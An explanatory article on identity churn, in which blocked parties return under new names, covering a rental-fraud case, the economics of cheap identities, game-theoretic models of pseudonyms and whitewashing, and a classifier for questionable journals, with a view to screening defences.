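# Identity churn: how blocked parties return under new names, and what it means for screening AI customers, models and agents

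## How a blocked party returns under a new name

Identity churn means dropping an identity that a service has blocked, or that has a bad record, and returning under a new one. Publishers of questionable journals change titles, phishers change domain names, and banned users open new accounts. Companies that sell access to AI models now see it among their customers. Economists and network engineers call it whitewashing. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) uses the word for a node with a poor reputation re-entering the network under a new identity.

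A screening system is a classifier, often with human reviewers, that decides which parties may join or stay on a service. Its decisions apply to an identity, which may be a journal title, a domain name, a developer account, or an API key (the credential a customer's software uses to call an AI model). An operator is the person or organisation behind one or more identities. Because services block identities, an operator can return by getting a new one.

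The case of Shray Goel and Shaunik Raheja, two cousins in the American short-term rental business, is unusually well documented. They began listing properties in 2013, and in 2015 the rental platform Vrbo banned them over repeated cancellations and guest complaints. They carried on through fake host accounts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Cousins Plead Guilty to Federal Crimes*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2024) gives some of the account names, including "Kris & Becky", "Jess & Tyler" and "Stephen F." It alleges that in 2018 and 2019 Vrbo paid them more than $1.5 million after banning them, and that Airbnb paid them more than $7 million on over 10,000 reservations.

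They did the same thing on a smaller scale with individual listings. When a listing collected bad reviews, they replaced it with a new one for the same property, which had a new listing number and no reviews. By August 2018, according to the indictment, one house in Los Angeles had at least six listing numbers on Airbnb. The houses stayed the same, and so did Goel's mobile number, which prosecutors say appeared in the subscriber details of email accounts behind two of the invented hosts. But the email provider held those details, and the rental platform may never have seen them.

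Both men pleaded guilty in April 2026, Goel to wire fraud and Raheja to obstruction of justice. *Calabasas Man Gets Prison for Online Rental Scam* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge sentenced Goel to a year and a day in prison, fined him $15,000 and left restitution to a later hearing. Unlike an account ban, the sentence applied to the operator himself, but it came eleven years after the ban.

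### Practices that resemble churn

Identity churn is different from changing content to fool a classifier, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an evasion attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies a sample so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer can respell a word until the filter lets the message through, all while using the same address. An operator who churns changes identity and may leave the content as it was. Training a classifier to recognize altered text therefore doesn't stop an operator from escaping a block based on the sender's record.

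In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities at the same time and makes them look like separate parties. The term dates from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which studied networks that guard against a bad participant by spreading work over several participants. That precaution fails if one party controls them all. In churn, the party uses identities one after another. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, make this distinction for Wikipedia, where moderators ban a "parent" account, its owner opens a "child" account, and moderators eventually ban the child too. In practice, operators do both. Some of the cousins' fake hosts dated back to 2014, before the Vrbo ban, so they had spares ready when they needed them. The indictment also alleges that they used one fake host to write glowing reviews of another's properties, which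 is a Sybil attack.

Impersonation uses the identity of a particular real person or firm. According to the indictment, Goel also did this by submitting other people's driver's licences as identification for two host accounts. Churn doesn't require a real person's identity. The name "Taylor & Ryan" only had to avoid identifying Goel and Raheja.

A blocked party can also buy an identity that somebody else has built up, and with it a good record. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is a name. He found that when outsiders cannot see a change of owner, a market in names always exists, and good firms are never the only buyers. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, recorded over $1 million of sales in six months in a market for social media accounts. Of the resold YouTube channels they followed, 53% later carried policy-sensitive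 content, meaning material, such as financial or political content, that YouTube regulates because it is open to abuse (much of it may break no rule). Someone who re-registers an expired domain name can likewise gain the trust placed in its former owner. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign that re-registered the lapsed domain of a defunct analytics service and used it to send card-stealing code to more than 40 online shops that still loaded files from it.

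When a YouTube channel is sold, the platform can still connect its old record to its new conduct, because every channel has a permanent ID that survives a change of name and subject. After identity churn, the two records are separate, and somebody has to notice that they belong together.

### What a new identity does to a classifier

Most of what a screening system checks is content, behaviour, history or infrastructure. Content is what the identity offers, such as the text of a website, the code of an app or the house in a listing's photographs. Behaviour is what it does, such as how often it cancels or how many messages it sends in an hour. History is its record, including its age, reviews, complaints and earlier verdicts. Infrastructure is what it runs on and pays with, such as hosting, devices, phone numbers and bank accounts.

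A new identity wipes a party's history. In the trust models studied in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013), a dishonest buyer who opens a new account gets the default starting trust of 0.5, however low the old account's score had fallen. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace where the traders are language models and sellers are asked whether they would take an identity reset that clears their negative reviews.

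A new identity starts with an empty behaviour log, but an operator in the same line of business will fill it with the same entries. The cousins' hosts, for example, kept cancelling at the last minute because the business made its money by double-booking. The time this evidence takes to build up again is a large part of the detection delay, which is the time from an identity's first use to its blocking.

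Content changes only if the operator is willing to change it, and the content is often what makes the operator money. Some infrastructure, such as an email address, is easy to replace, while a bank account is harder. Anything that stays the same when the operator changes identity is a persistent trait. Linking means using these traits to infer that a new identity belongs to an operator the service has already blocked.

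Suppose a website classifier adds up points for suspicion and blocks any site that scores 60 or more. A scam site gets 30 points for its content, 40 for past complaints and 20 for sharing a host with other bad sites. The classifier blocks it, and the operator puts the same site on the same host under a new domain name.

| Input | Old identity | New identity |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 30 | 30 |
| History | 40 | 0 |
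| Shared hosting | 20 | 20 |
| Total (block at 60) | 90 | 50 |

The site passes even though the classifier has read every input correctly. The new domain has no complaints against it, but it is arguably a mistake to treat a lack of history as a clean history.

The service can repair this in three ways. It can lower the threshold to 50, which catches the returning site but also every honest new site that has somewhat similar text and shares that host. It can add 10 points to any site without a record, which also catches the returning site by bringing it to exactly 60. This is a newcomer penalty, meaning worse treatment of every new identity until it has built a record. Or it can link the two sites through the content and hosting they share and carry the 40 points across, which restores the score to 90 without affecting unrelated newcomers. If the operator also changes host, the score drops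 to 30, the 10-point penalty is far too small to catch the site, and the service can link the two sites only through their content.

The example also shows how a classifier can perform better in testing than in use. Classifiers are usually judged by precision, the share of flagged items that are truly bad, and recall, the share of truly bad items that are flagged. If a service has 100 scam sites and its classifier flags 80 sites, 60 of them scams, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. A classifier that relies heavily on a site's history will have high recall when tested on sites with long complaint records, but that recall will not carry over to the same operators' new sites on their first day.

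### When churn pays

Whether an operator bothers to return is mostly arithmetic. Say a new identity costs *c*, earns *r* per day, and lasts *L* days on average before the service blocks it. Each identity brings in *rL* and costs *c*, so churn pays when

*rL* > *c*, or equally *L* > *c*/*r*.

Research on file-sharing networks has long made this comparison. In *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011), each participant weighs the burden of leaving and rejoining against the future benefit of a better reputation. The paper proposes setting newcomers' starting reputation just low enough that leaving and rejoining is not worthwhile.

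At *r* = $20 a day and *c* = $10, the break-even life is half a day, so the operator makes a profit on average if screening takes longer than twelve hours. If *c* rises to $200, the break-even life is ten days.

Now suppose the system takes three days to catch the $10 identity. Each identity earns $60, for a profit of $50. An operator who replaces each one immediately uses about 120 a year and makes roughly $6,000. The service catches every identity, so its recall is 100% and its dashboard records about 120 successful blocks, yet the operator is on the service every day of the year. Precision and recall count identities without measuring time, so neither would reveal the problem.

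Real values of *c* can be far below $10. Many platforms make a new user confirm a code sent by text message, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell those confirmations. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, puts the average price at $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices vary widely by country, averaging $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. The prices come from an index that *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. At $0.10 and $20 a day, the break-even life is about seven minutes. The real break-even life is longer, because a working account needs more than a confirmation and some confirmations fail. When the Cambridge researchers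 tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's confirmations worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.

A defender can also overestimate *c* by assuming that the operator pays the full price for each identity. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) show that if a resource costs *K* and supports *m* identities, each with an additional cost *s*, the cost per identity at full use is *K*/*m* + *s*, where the defender may have assumed *K* + *s*. Suppose the $10 identity consists of an $8 phone number and $2 of other expenses, and the number can be used for four accounts. The true cost is then $4, and the break-even life falls from twelve hours to under five. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

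Their model covers identities that exist at the same time, but not successive identities that reuse the same resource, which is the case that matters most for churn. Douceur addressed a version of this case in 2002, proving that if a system checks identities one at a time, a single participant can present an endless succession of them, because the resources used to pass each check become free again for the next. If a phone number still works for new sign-ups after the service bans the account, the operator only has to buy it once. If the service bans the number too, the operator must buy another, and *c* goes back up.

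The rule also assumes steady income, which some kinds of abuse do not produce. A phishing page may collect most of its passwords in the first hours. In that case, total income over the identity's life should replace *rL*, and cutting days from a long detection delay barely reduces that total. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a regression on 28,000 phishing domains, where how fast registrars took domains down had little bearing on how many malicious ones they attracted. The paper's explanation is that even a short time online can bring in enough to be worthwhile.

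### Delays and waiting periods

Setting up again takes time, say *d* days, during which the operator earns nothing. This delay does not move the break-even point, because the profit on each identity is still *rL* − *c*. It only spreads that profit over a longer cycle, so the operator makes (*rL* − *c*)/(*L* + *d*) per day. With the three-day identity from before, profit falls from about $17 a day with no delay to $12.50 with a one-day delay and $5 with a week's delay, but it stays positive however long the delay. The break-even point changes only if idle days cost money, as they do for an operator with staff or rent to pay. At *f* dollars per idle day, churn is profitable when *rL* > *c* + *fd*, so with *f* at $10 a five-day delay uses up the whole profit.

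A waiting period of *w* days bars a new identity from earning at first. Some services impose one by rule, and *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* includes a simple policy of this kind for websites, which refuses to load anything from a domain registered too recently. What it achieves depends on whether the screening system can learn anything while the identity waits. If it can, because the content is already up for inspection or the sign-up details are there to compare with those of banned accounts, then the wait eats into the identity's life. It earns for only *L* − *w* days, and churn pays when

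*r*(*L* − *w*) > *c*, or *L* > *w* + *c*/*r*.

A one-week wait raises the break-even life of the $10 identity from half a day to seven and a half days, which gives reviewers much more time. But if there is nothing to detect until the identity starts work, the wait only adds to the set-up time and hardly affects an operator who registers identities well in advance. Waiting periods are much more useful to a service that investigates new identities during them.

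Holding back payment works similarly. Airbnb held a guest's payment until 24 hours after check-in, and it could cancel payouts to hosts who repeatedly cancelled on guests. Such a hold denies an operator income if the platform catches them before releasing the money, but it did little about hosts who stayed on the platform for months.

### Four levers

Under this rule, a service can detect blocked parties faster, make identities more expensive, reduce what newcomers can earn, or link new identities to blocked ones. The three-day identity, which earns $20 a day and costs $10, shows roughly how far a service would have to take each measure if it used no other.

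Detection time would have to fall from three days to less than half a day. To decide that quickly, the service must judge on less evidence, so it either accepts lower precision or pays for more reviewers. Detection in practice can be much slower. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) reports a median of 60 days from a malicious domain's creation to its first detection.

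Making identities more expensive would mean raising *c* above $60, through a fee, a deposit or identity verification (tying the account to a real person or company through documents, biometrics or business records). *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) points out, about file sharing, that a high price also discourages legitimate newcomers, but the effect is very uneven. Someone who keeps an account for three years pays the $60 once, or about five cents a day, while an operator whom the service catches every three days pays $20 a day. The honest users hurt most are those who want the service only briefly, cannot afford $60 or have no passport.

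There is some evidence that price affects abuse. Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the registration fee was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and strict registration rules with 63% fewer. These are correlations across registrars and domain endings, and part of the effect is surely that malicious operators choose the cheapest place to register. When the Chinese registry raised the minimum price of a .cn domain from about 12–15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements, spammers moved to other endings, so the change helped .cn more than it helped people who receive spam.

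Cutting newcomers' income would mean using volume caps, low visibility or delayed payouts to keep a new identity's earnings below about $3.33 a day. These limits are again a newcomer penalty. Friedman and Resnick (1999) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable where names are free.

Linking differs in that it targets operators the service has already caught. Suppose it recognises a share *p* of returning identities at registration, before they earn anything. The operator still pays for those identities, so churn is profitable only when (1 − *p*)*rL* > *c*. In the running example, *p* would have to exceed 83% to make churn unprofitable. If identities cost $30, 50% would be enough. Linking also raises *c*, since an operator who wants to avoid recognition has to replace the phone, payment account and hosting along with the name. But a linking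 error harms a newcomer more than a fee or a cap does. Two people in one building can share a network address, as Niverthi and colleagues point out, and a false match bans an innocent newcomer for what a stranger did.

A service can combine these measures, and their effects multiply. Suppose a service still takes three days to detect the same $10 identity, but it halves what newcomers can earn, adds a one-day wait during which detection is already running, and links half of the returning identities at registration. Any one of these measures alone leaves churn comfortably profitable. With all three, the operator's expected income is 0.5 × $10 × 2 days, or $10, which equals the cost of the identity.

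## What game theory says about cheap identities

Fees, caps and waiting periods burden honest newcomers because of what returning operators do. Friedman and Resnick proved that cleverer rules can remove almost none of that burden if new names are free and nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer.

Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. In every period, each member of a large community meets a random partner. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the partner loses 1. At the end of the period, a fraction *α* of the members leave for good and as many newcomers arrive, so the average stay is 1/*α* periods. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but any member can take a new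 name for free and then look exactly like a newcomer.

When names are permanent, a simple rule can sustain cooperation: members cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last period and cooperate with everyone else. A member who breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period if they are still there, so they gain nothing overall as long as the expected loss, 2(1 − *α*), is at least 1. When new names are free, the rule fails because a member who breaks it can return as a newcomer, and the others will cooperate with them.

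### Paying dues

The remedy is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. When an established member meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established member cheats with some probability *q*. All other pairs in good standing cooperate. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", and they found milder versions of it online. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back.

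Whether this is stable depends on what a cheat loses by starting again. Cheating gains 1 now. With probability 1 − *α* the cheat is still there next period and has to return as a newcomer. Most likely they meet an established member, and if that member takes dues they earn −1 where they would have earned 1. If they meet another newcomer, they miss the chance to take 1 in dues themselves. The average loss when dues apply is 2(1 − *α*) + *α*, or 2 − *α*, so nobody gains by cheating and returning if

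(1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)*q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the members leave each period (*α* = 0.1), *q* must be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or 58%. A newcomer's expected payoff in the first period then falls from 1 to about −0.05. Established members gain part of what newcomers lose, but each act of cheating also lowers the total payoff by one unit, so the average payoff across the community falls from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95.

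| Members leaving each period | Average stay | How often established members must cheat newcomers | Payoff lost across the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 periods | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 58% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4 periods | 76% | 14.3% |

The loss is small for a community of long-standing members, but it falls on people who stay briefly, including anyone who just wanted to look around. In the 10% case, a newcomer loses 1.05 in the first period and recovers about 0.06 in each later one from the dues of people who arrive afterwards. Breaking even takes 18 more periods, but the average stay is only ten.

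Friedman and Resnick also describe a case where the harm wasn't financial. A girl who said she was 15 spent months corresponding with an online support group for parents of premature babies, and turned out to be a fraud. The group of about 400 members then began asking people to prove they were such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

### Why cleverer rules don't help much

Punishing every newcomer seems wasteful when most have done nothing wrong. One alternative is for everybody to cooperate until somebody cheats, and then for everybody to cheat forever. Changing names does not help a cheater under this rule, so in theory the rule produces full cooperation without dues. Milder variants suspend cooperation for a few periods, or require dues only after a period in which somebody cheated.

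These rules fail once people make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick let each player slip with a small probability, for instance by pressing the wrong key or losing the connection mid-game. In a community of 10,000 where one action in a thousand goes wrong, an average period has ten slips, and a period with none occurs about once in 22,000. Permanent punishment would start almost immediately, and dues that apply only after cheating would apply in almost every period. A few malicious members would have the same effect, and a rule that lets one person wreck a whole community may well attract them.

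The proof that no other rule avoids the problem starts from the same fact. When slips happen all the time, one more act of cheating hardly changes how the whole community behaves next period, so collective punishment cannot deter an individual. Deterrence therefore requires established members to earn enough more than newcomers to outweigh the gain from cheating. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for established members to cheat newcomers, because somebody then receives part of what the newcomer loses. Limiting newcomers to small stakes is less efficient, since it holds them back without benefiting anyone. The caps and waiting periods that real services use are mostly of this less efficient kind, but a rental platform, for example, could hardly let its established hosts cheat new guests instead.

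### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

An entry fee replaces dues with a payment in money, so no cooperation is lost. If the community shares the fees among its members, the average member gets the money back. But those shares give people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and anyone who expects a short stay won't recover the fee.

If the fees go elsewhere, the scheme works poorly when members differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a tenth of the members leave each period and rich members mind losing a given sum a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A cheat has a 0.9 chance of returning and paying the fee, so a fee of about 1.1 deters a poor member, but deterring a rich one takes about 111. A poor member's entire stay is worth at most 10, so any fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. The same problem arises when some members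 get more out of the community than others, and an operator who earns far more from an account than an honest user does is in the rich member's position.

They prefer a remedy they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted issuer gives each person at most one identifier for each community. People can still take free names, but members cheat anyone who does, so an honest person has no reason to use one. The rule for permanent names then works again, newcomers face no penalty, and the only losses come from mistakes. Personhood credentials are a modern form of this idea.

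The issuer has to know who is applying so that it can refuse a second request. To keep the issuer from tracking people afterwards, Friedman and Resnick use a blind signature. They compare this to signing the outside of an envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter without the signer ever reading it.

In a small example of the RSA signature scheme, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The exponent 7 is secret. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33, and the remainder should be the original number.

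1. The applicant chooses 5 as her pseudonym and 2 as a random disguise. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends in the 7 under her real name.
2. The issuer confirms that she has not applied before and signs the 7, which gives 28.
3. She divides 28 by her disguise, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

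The issuer has seen 7 and 28. The community sees 5 and 14, which the issuer cannot match to her application. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Some gaps remain. An issuer that watches when new pseudonyms appear can guess whose they are, so applicants should wait a random time before using them. A person can also collect several identifiers by applying in other people's names. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their names, but Goel had no trouble finding other people's driver's licences to submit. One identifier for all online auctions makes people more accountable than one for Beanie Baby auctions alone, but it also lets strangers connect activities that a person would rather keep separate. Punishment in the model lasts only one period, whereas if a service bans people permanently, someone it bans by mistake has no second identifier to use.

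### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

Once-only identifiers depend on an issuer that everyone trusts, and Douceur argued that large systems need such an issuer. He considered computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted issuer, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to two machines is that together they can do something one machine could not, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one.

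Solving a computing puzzle is weak evidence that a participant is distinct, because some machines are much faster than others. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can pass as *ρ* participants. If the weakest machine is an old phone, an attacker with a server a thousand times as fast can pass as a thousand participants. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once, so that the attacker cannot reuse resources. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a verifier can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but honest participants then have to fill most of their disks with it.

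Participants could instead accept anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. But an attacker who obtains *q* identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even a weak attacker can obtain multiple identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker shows a different identity to each group of *q* testers, and each group vouches for the one it saw. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, a machine no better than the weakest in the system can obtain 100 identities.

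Keeping fakes out would therefore require that participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone test identities at the same time, and that more participants vouch for each identity than there are bad participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. His model already favored defenders by assuming that every message between honest machines arrives and that attackers cannot flood the network.

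This matters even for companies such as Airbnb, which are central authorities on their own platforms, because controlling accounts doesn't tell a company whether two of them belong to different people. It relies on phone companies, banks and passport offices for that, and its checks are only as good as theirs. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* similarly criticizes Douceur for offering no way for an authority to ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, and says that in practice this takes manual or in-person work.

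Later researchers looked for evidence in social connections. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, describes systems such as SybilRank, which spread trust outwards from known honest accounts and rely on the assumption that fake accounts have few links to honest ones. Prost notes that attacks at the edges of the network defeat these methods, and that rate limits work only if creating identities takes money or effort. With a limit of ten messages a day per account, somebody who can open a thousand accounts can send 10,000 messages a day.

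### Strangers in file-sharing networks

Researchers could study both problems in real file-sharing networks, where members' computers supply files to each other and many members take files without sharing any. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) reports that about 70% of Gnutella users shared no files in 2000, and that free-riders made up 85% by 2005.

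*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models members who differ in generosity. A member contributes if their generosity exceeds the burden of contributing. That burden is 1 divided by the share of members who contribute, so it rises as others drop out. If generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 5, about 72% of members can keep contributing. If the top of the range falls to 4, half can, and below 4 the system collapses. Near that threshold, there is good reason to punish free-riders with worse service, which gives them a reason to come back under new names.

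Penalising all newcomers removes that reason, and in this model it seriously harms performance only when turnover is high. This agrees with Friedman and Resnick's formula, because each member bears the penalty once, on arrival, so the total loss is larger when more members are new.

*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) used simulations to compare ways of treating strangers. Some players always helped, some never helped and changed identity after every transaction, and the rest helped others according to how much those others had given. When this last group helped all strangers, cooperation failed completely. Refusing all strangers worked if players pooled their records, because a newcomer could then earn a reputation by helping anyone. It failed if players knew only their own dealings, because honest strangers refused each other and never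 began cooperating. Even with pooled records, it failed if the starting population included no players who always helped.

Identities also have to cost more to deter cheating when turnover is higher and relationships are shorter. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), studied players who cooperate with strangers and then copy their partner's last move. Cheating a cooperator earns 5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, and after each round the game continues with probability *w*. Cheating and then changing names is no longer worthwhile when an identity costs more than (5 − 3)/*w*, which is about 2.2 if *w* is 0.9 and about 2.9 if *w* is 0.7.

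They also looked at a version with free identities and shared records, in which members help a stranger with probability *p*. The whitewashers lose only if *p* is below one half, and even that may not be enough. That threshold assumes equal numbers of members in good and bad standing at the start, so it isn't a rule of thumb for real services. Once the whitewashers are gone, the average payoff is proportional to *p*, so a community that helps 40% of strangers gets only 40% of the payoff from full cooperation. One reason the loss is so much larger than in Friedman and Resnick's model is that this reputation system can't distinguish caution from bad behaviour, so refusing a stranger damages the refuser's own standing. In Friedman and Resnick's model, refusing a stranger counts as following the rules.

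### How low to set a starting reputation

A service with numerical reputations can build the penalty into the score a newcomer starts with. Prost cites Sporas, a reputation system that starts everyone at the minimum, so nobody can raise their score by changing names. This is safe but may be harsher than necessary. The alternative is to find the highest starting score at which returning under a new name still brings no advantage.

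*Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* calculates how low a newcomer's starting reputation must be to deter whitewashing, which means rejoining under a new name to escape a bad reputation. In the network it models, reputations run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, and better reputations bring more service. With the most favourable link between reputation and service, an established contributor gets about 71% of what they request and supplies about 62% of what others request from them, a net gain of just under 10% of a request each time. A whitewasher supplies nothing and gets whatever newcomers get, so newcomers must receive less than about 10% of what they request. A starting reputation of 0.036 achieves this.

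The penalty can also be time without service. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* derives how long a member whose reputation has dropped to zero must go unserved to remove the incentive to refuse uploads. Suppose a member gives up 1 unit of value per period by uploading, gains a net 0.5 per period from taking part, and values each period at 90% of the one before. Missing the next two periods would lose the member 0.86, less than the 1 saved by not uploading, but missing three would lose them 1.22, so three periods are enough. If members make ten uploads per period and 1% of uploads fail for technical reasons, the minimum rises to four, because honest members sometimes lose their reputation too, which makes good standing worth less.

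Both calculations fix the penalty in advance, although the number of whitewashers may change. An adaptive policy treats newcomers according to how recent newcomers behaved. In the version that Feldman and colleagues simulated, a member helps a stranger with a probability equal to the services strangers have provided divided by those they have consumed, counting roughly the last ten. If the two are equal at first, the probability falls from 100% to 52% after four strangers in a row take without giving. The policy did as well as refusing all strangers until the share of the population leaving after each round reached about 10%. Unlike refusing all strangers, it also let cooperation start when members knew only their own dealings.

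*Avoiding Whitewashing* adjusts the starting reputation, lowering it when whitewashing seems to increase. The network cannot observe whitewashers, so it estimates their number from arrivals that it can't otherwise explain. If a network of 1,000 grows by 20 while 30 members with good reputations leave, it expects 50 arrivals. If 80 arrive, it counts the other 30 as whitewashers. But that number only matches how many members left with poor reputations, and some of those members may have been honest newcomers who gave up. Treating newcomers badly could then drive more of them away, which would raise the estimate and make their treatment worse.

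### Where the assumptions fail

These models assume that people act on calculated self-interest. That is too pessimistic about ordinary users, since 15% of Gnutella's users kept sharing files when they could have downloaded without sharing. The assumption is much more accurate for operators who run abuse as a business. It doesn't fit people who want to do harm for its own sake, because no dues will deter them. Friedman and Resnick allow for such people, but only as a very small part of the population.

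A more serious problem is that the community has to know how much a member gains by cheating. In the model, the gain is exactly 1. With a tenth of the members leaving each period, a cheat who returns under a new name loses at most 1.71, even if established members cheat every newcomer they meet, so any fraud that brings in more than that is profitable. The community could make dues last longer, but it would have to set them for the most lucrative fraud it expects, and they would apply to every honest newcomer too.

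The models also assume that everyone learns of cheating by the next period. If detection takes longer, one identity can cheat many times, and the dues must outweigh the combined gains, much as the break-even rule required an identity to cost more than it would earn in its lifetime. An operator can also accept the dues, build a good record and then exploit it. When Feldman and colleagues simulated such "traitors" with records that never expired, cooperation collapsed after one player turned traitor and the others copied them. Giving more weight to recent behaviour prevented the collapse.

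Linking removes the key assumption that a returning cheat looks exactly like a newcomer. In the 10% example, if the community recognises 30% of returning cheats and punishes them as it would under permanent names, established members can cut the rate at which they cheat newcomers from 58% to about 38%. If it recognises more than 56%, they need not cheat newcomers at all. Friedman and Resnick's conclusion that free names unavoidably make the community worse off no longer holds, nor does the case for giving every newcomer the same very low starting reputation. Perfect linking restores the full cooperation possible under permanent names.

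This works only if a cheat who is recognised suffers for it, here through a period of bad treatment. An operator who can keep trying free names until the service fails to recognise one will get past a 56% filter in a few minutes.

A service also has to weigh the harm from false matches against that from dues. In the same example, the average newcomer loses about half a unit to dues over their whole stay, while a newcomer permanently banned by mistake loses all ten units the stay was worth. If the service wrongly bans more than about one newcomer in 19, linking harms honest people more than dues would.

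Douceur's result still holds when a screener links identities by the traits they share. A shared bank account is good evidence that two identities belong to one operator, but two identities with nothing in common may still belong to the same operator. An operator who replaces every persistent trait looks like a newcomer again, so Friedman and Resnick's result applies in full to that operator.

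## Questionable journals

A publisher can give a journal a new title and web address in an afternoon. Replacing its papers, editors and website code takes more work, and publishers who relaunch journals often leave some of these unchanged. Investigators have used the unchanged parts to link new titles to old operators.

### How the business works

Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge authors a fee instead. *Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) estimates that authors paid $2.76 billion in such fees in 2023, up from $0.59 billion in 2014. Legitimate journals have outside experts review a paper before publishing it, but questionable journals take the fee and skip or fake this peer review. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist who studies these journals,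 says they usually ask for $500 or $1,000 and then simply post the author's PDF on their website.

An extra paper costs such a publisher almost nothing, so profit depends on attracting authors, and authors care a great deal about indexing. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial databases that cover only selected journals. *Invasion of the journal snatchers* (Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar, 2025) explains that researchers in many countries need papers in those journals to advance their careers or win funding. Losing a place in a database is therefore expensive. When Web of Science dropped the very large journal Cureus in October 2025, the news site Retraction Watch noted that researchers may be less likely to submit to a delisted journal (quoted in forestglip, *Scientific research journals and publishers*).

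Other screeners only publish lists. Volunteers at the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) vet journals and list the ones that meet their standards. Jeffrey Beall, the librarian who coined the term "predatory journal", kept a blacklist until January 2017. The company Cabells sells a blacklist of more than 20,000 titles, according to Research Information's *Cabells’ Predatory Reports database passes 20,000-journal milestone*. A blacklist costs a journal money only if authors or their employers act on it, and some authors don't want to. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates research integrity at the University of Sydney, told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that many researchers may knowingly publish in questionable journals, some because they can't afford the fees elsewhere.

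### A classifier for journals

Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Acuña published a classifier for questionable journals in *Science Advances* in August 2025. They trained it on 12,869 journals listed in DOAJ and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*.

The features come from a journal's website and its papers. Acuña told Beadle, in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*, that the software looks for a page naming the editorial board and checks whether those people appear in databases of researchers. It also assesses whether the site looks professional, how the site is coded, and whether the text contains many grammatical errors. The papers supply the number of articles, the authors' affiliations, how often they cite themselves, and their h-index. (An author with an h-index of 10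 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.) Questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles, and their authors tended to list more affiliations and cite themselves more.

Many websites block automated visitors, so the team also built a version that relies mainly on data about papers and citations. It performed somewhat worse than the full model but could cover far more journals. The team ran the classifier on 15,191 journals from Unpaywall, a directory of free research articles. DOAJ lists only about 2,000 of those journals.

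| | Questionable | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 | 1,437 |
| Not flagged | about 1,780 | about 11,970 | 13,754 |
| Total | about 2,870 | about 12,320 | 15,191 |

Of the 1,437 journals the classifier flagged, 1,092 were questionable, a precision of 76%. It caught 1,092 of about 2,870 questionable journals, a recall of 38%. Acuña gives a false positive rate of about 24%, meaning the share of flagged journals that turned out to be fine. The classifier wrongly flags about 2.8% of legitimate journals.

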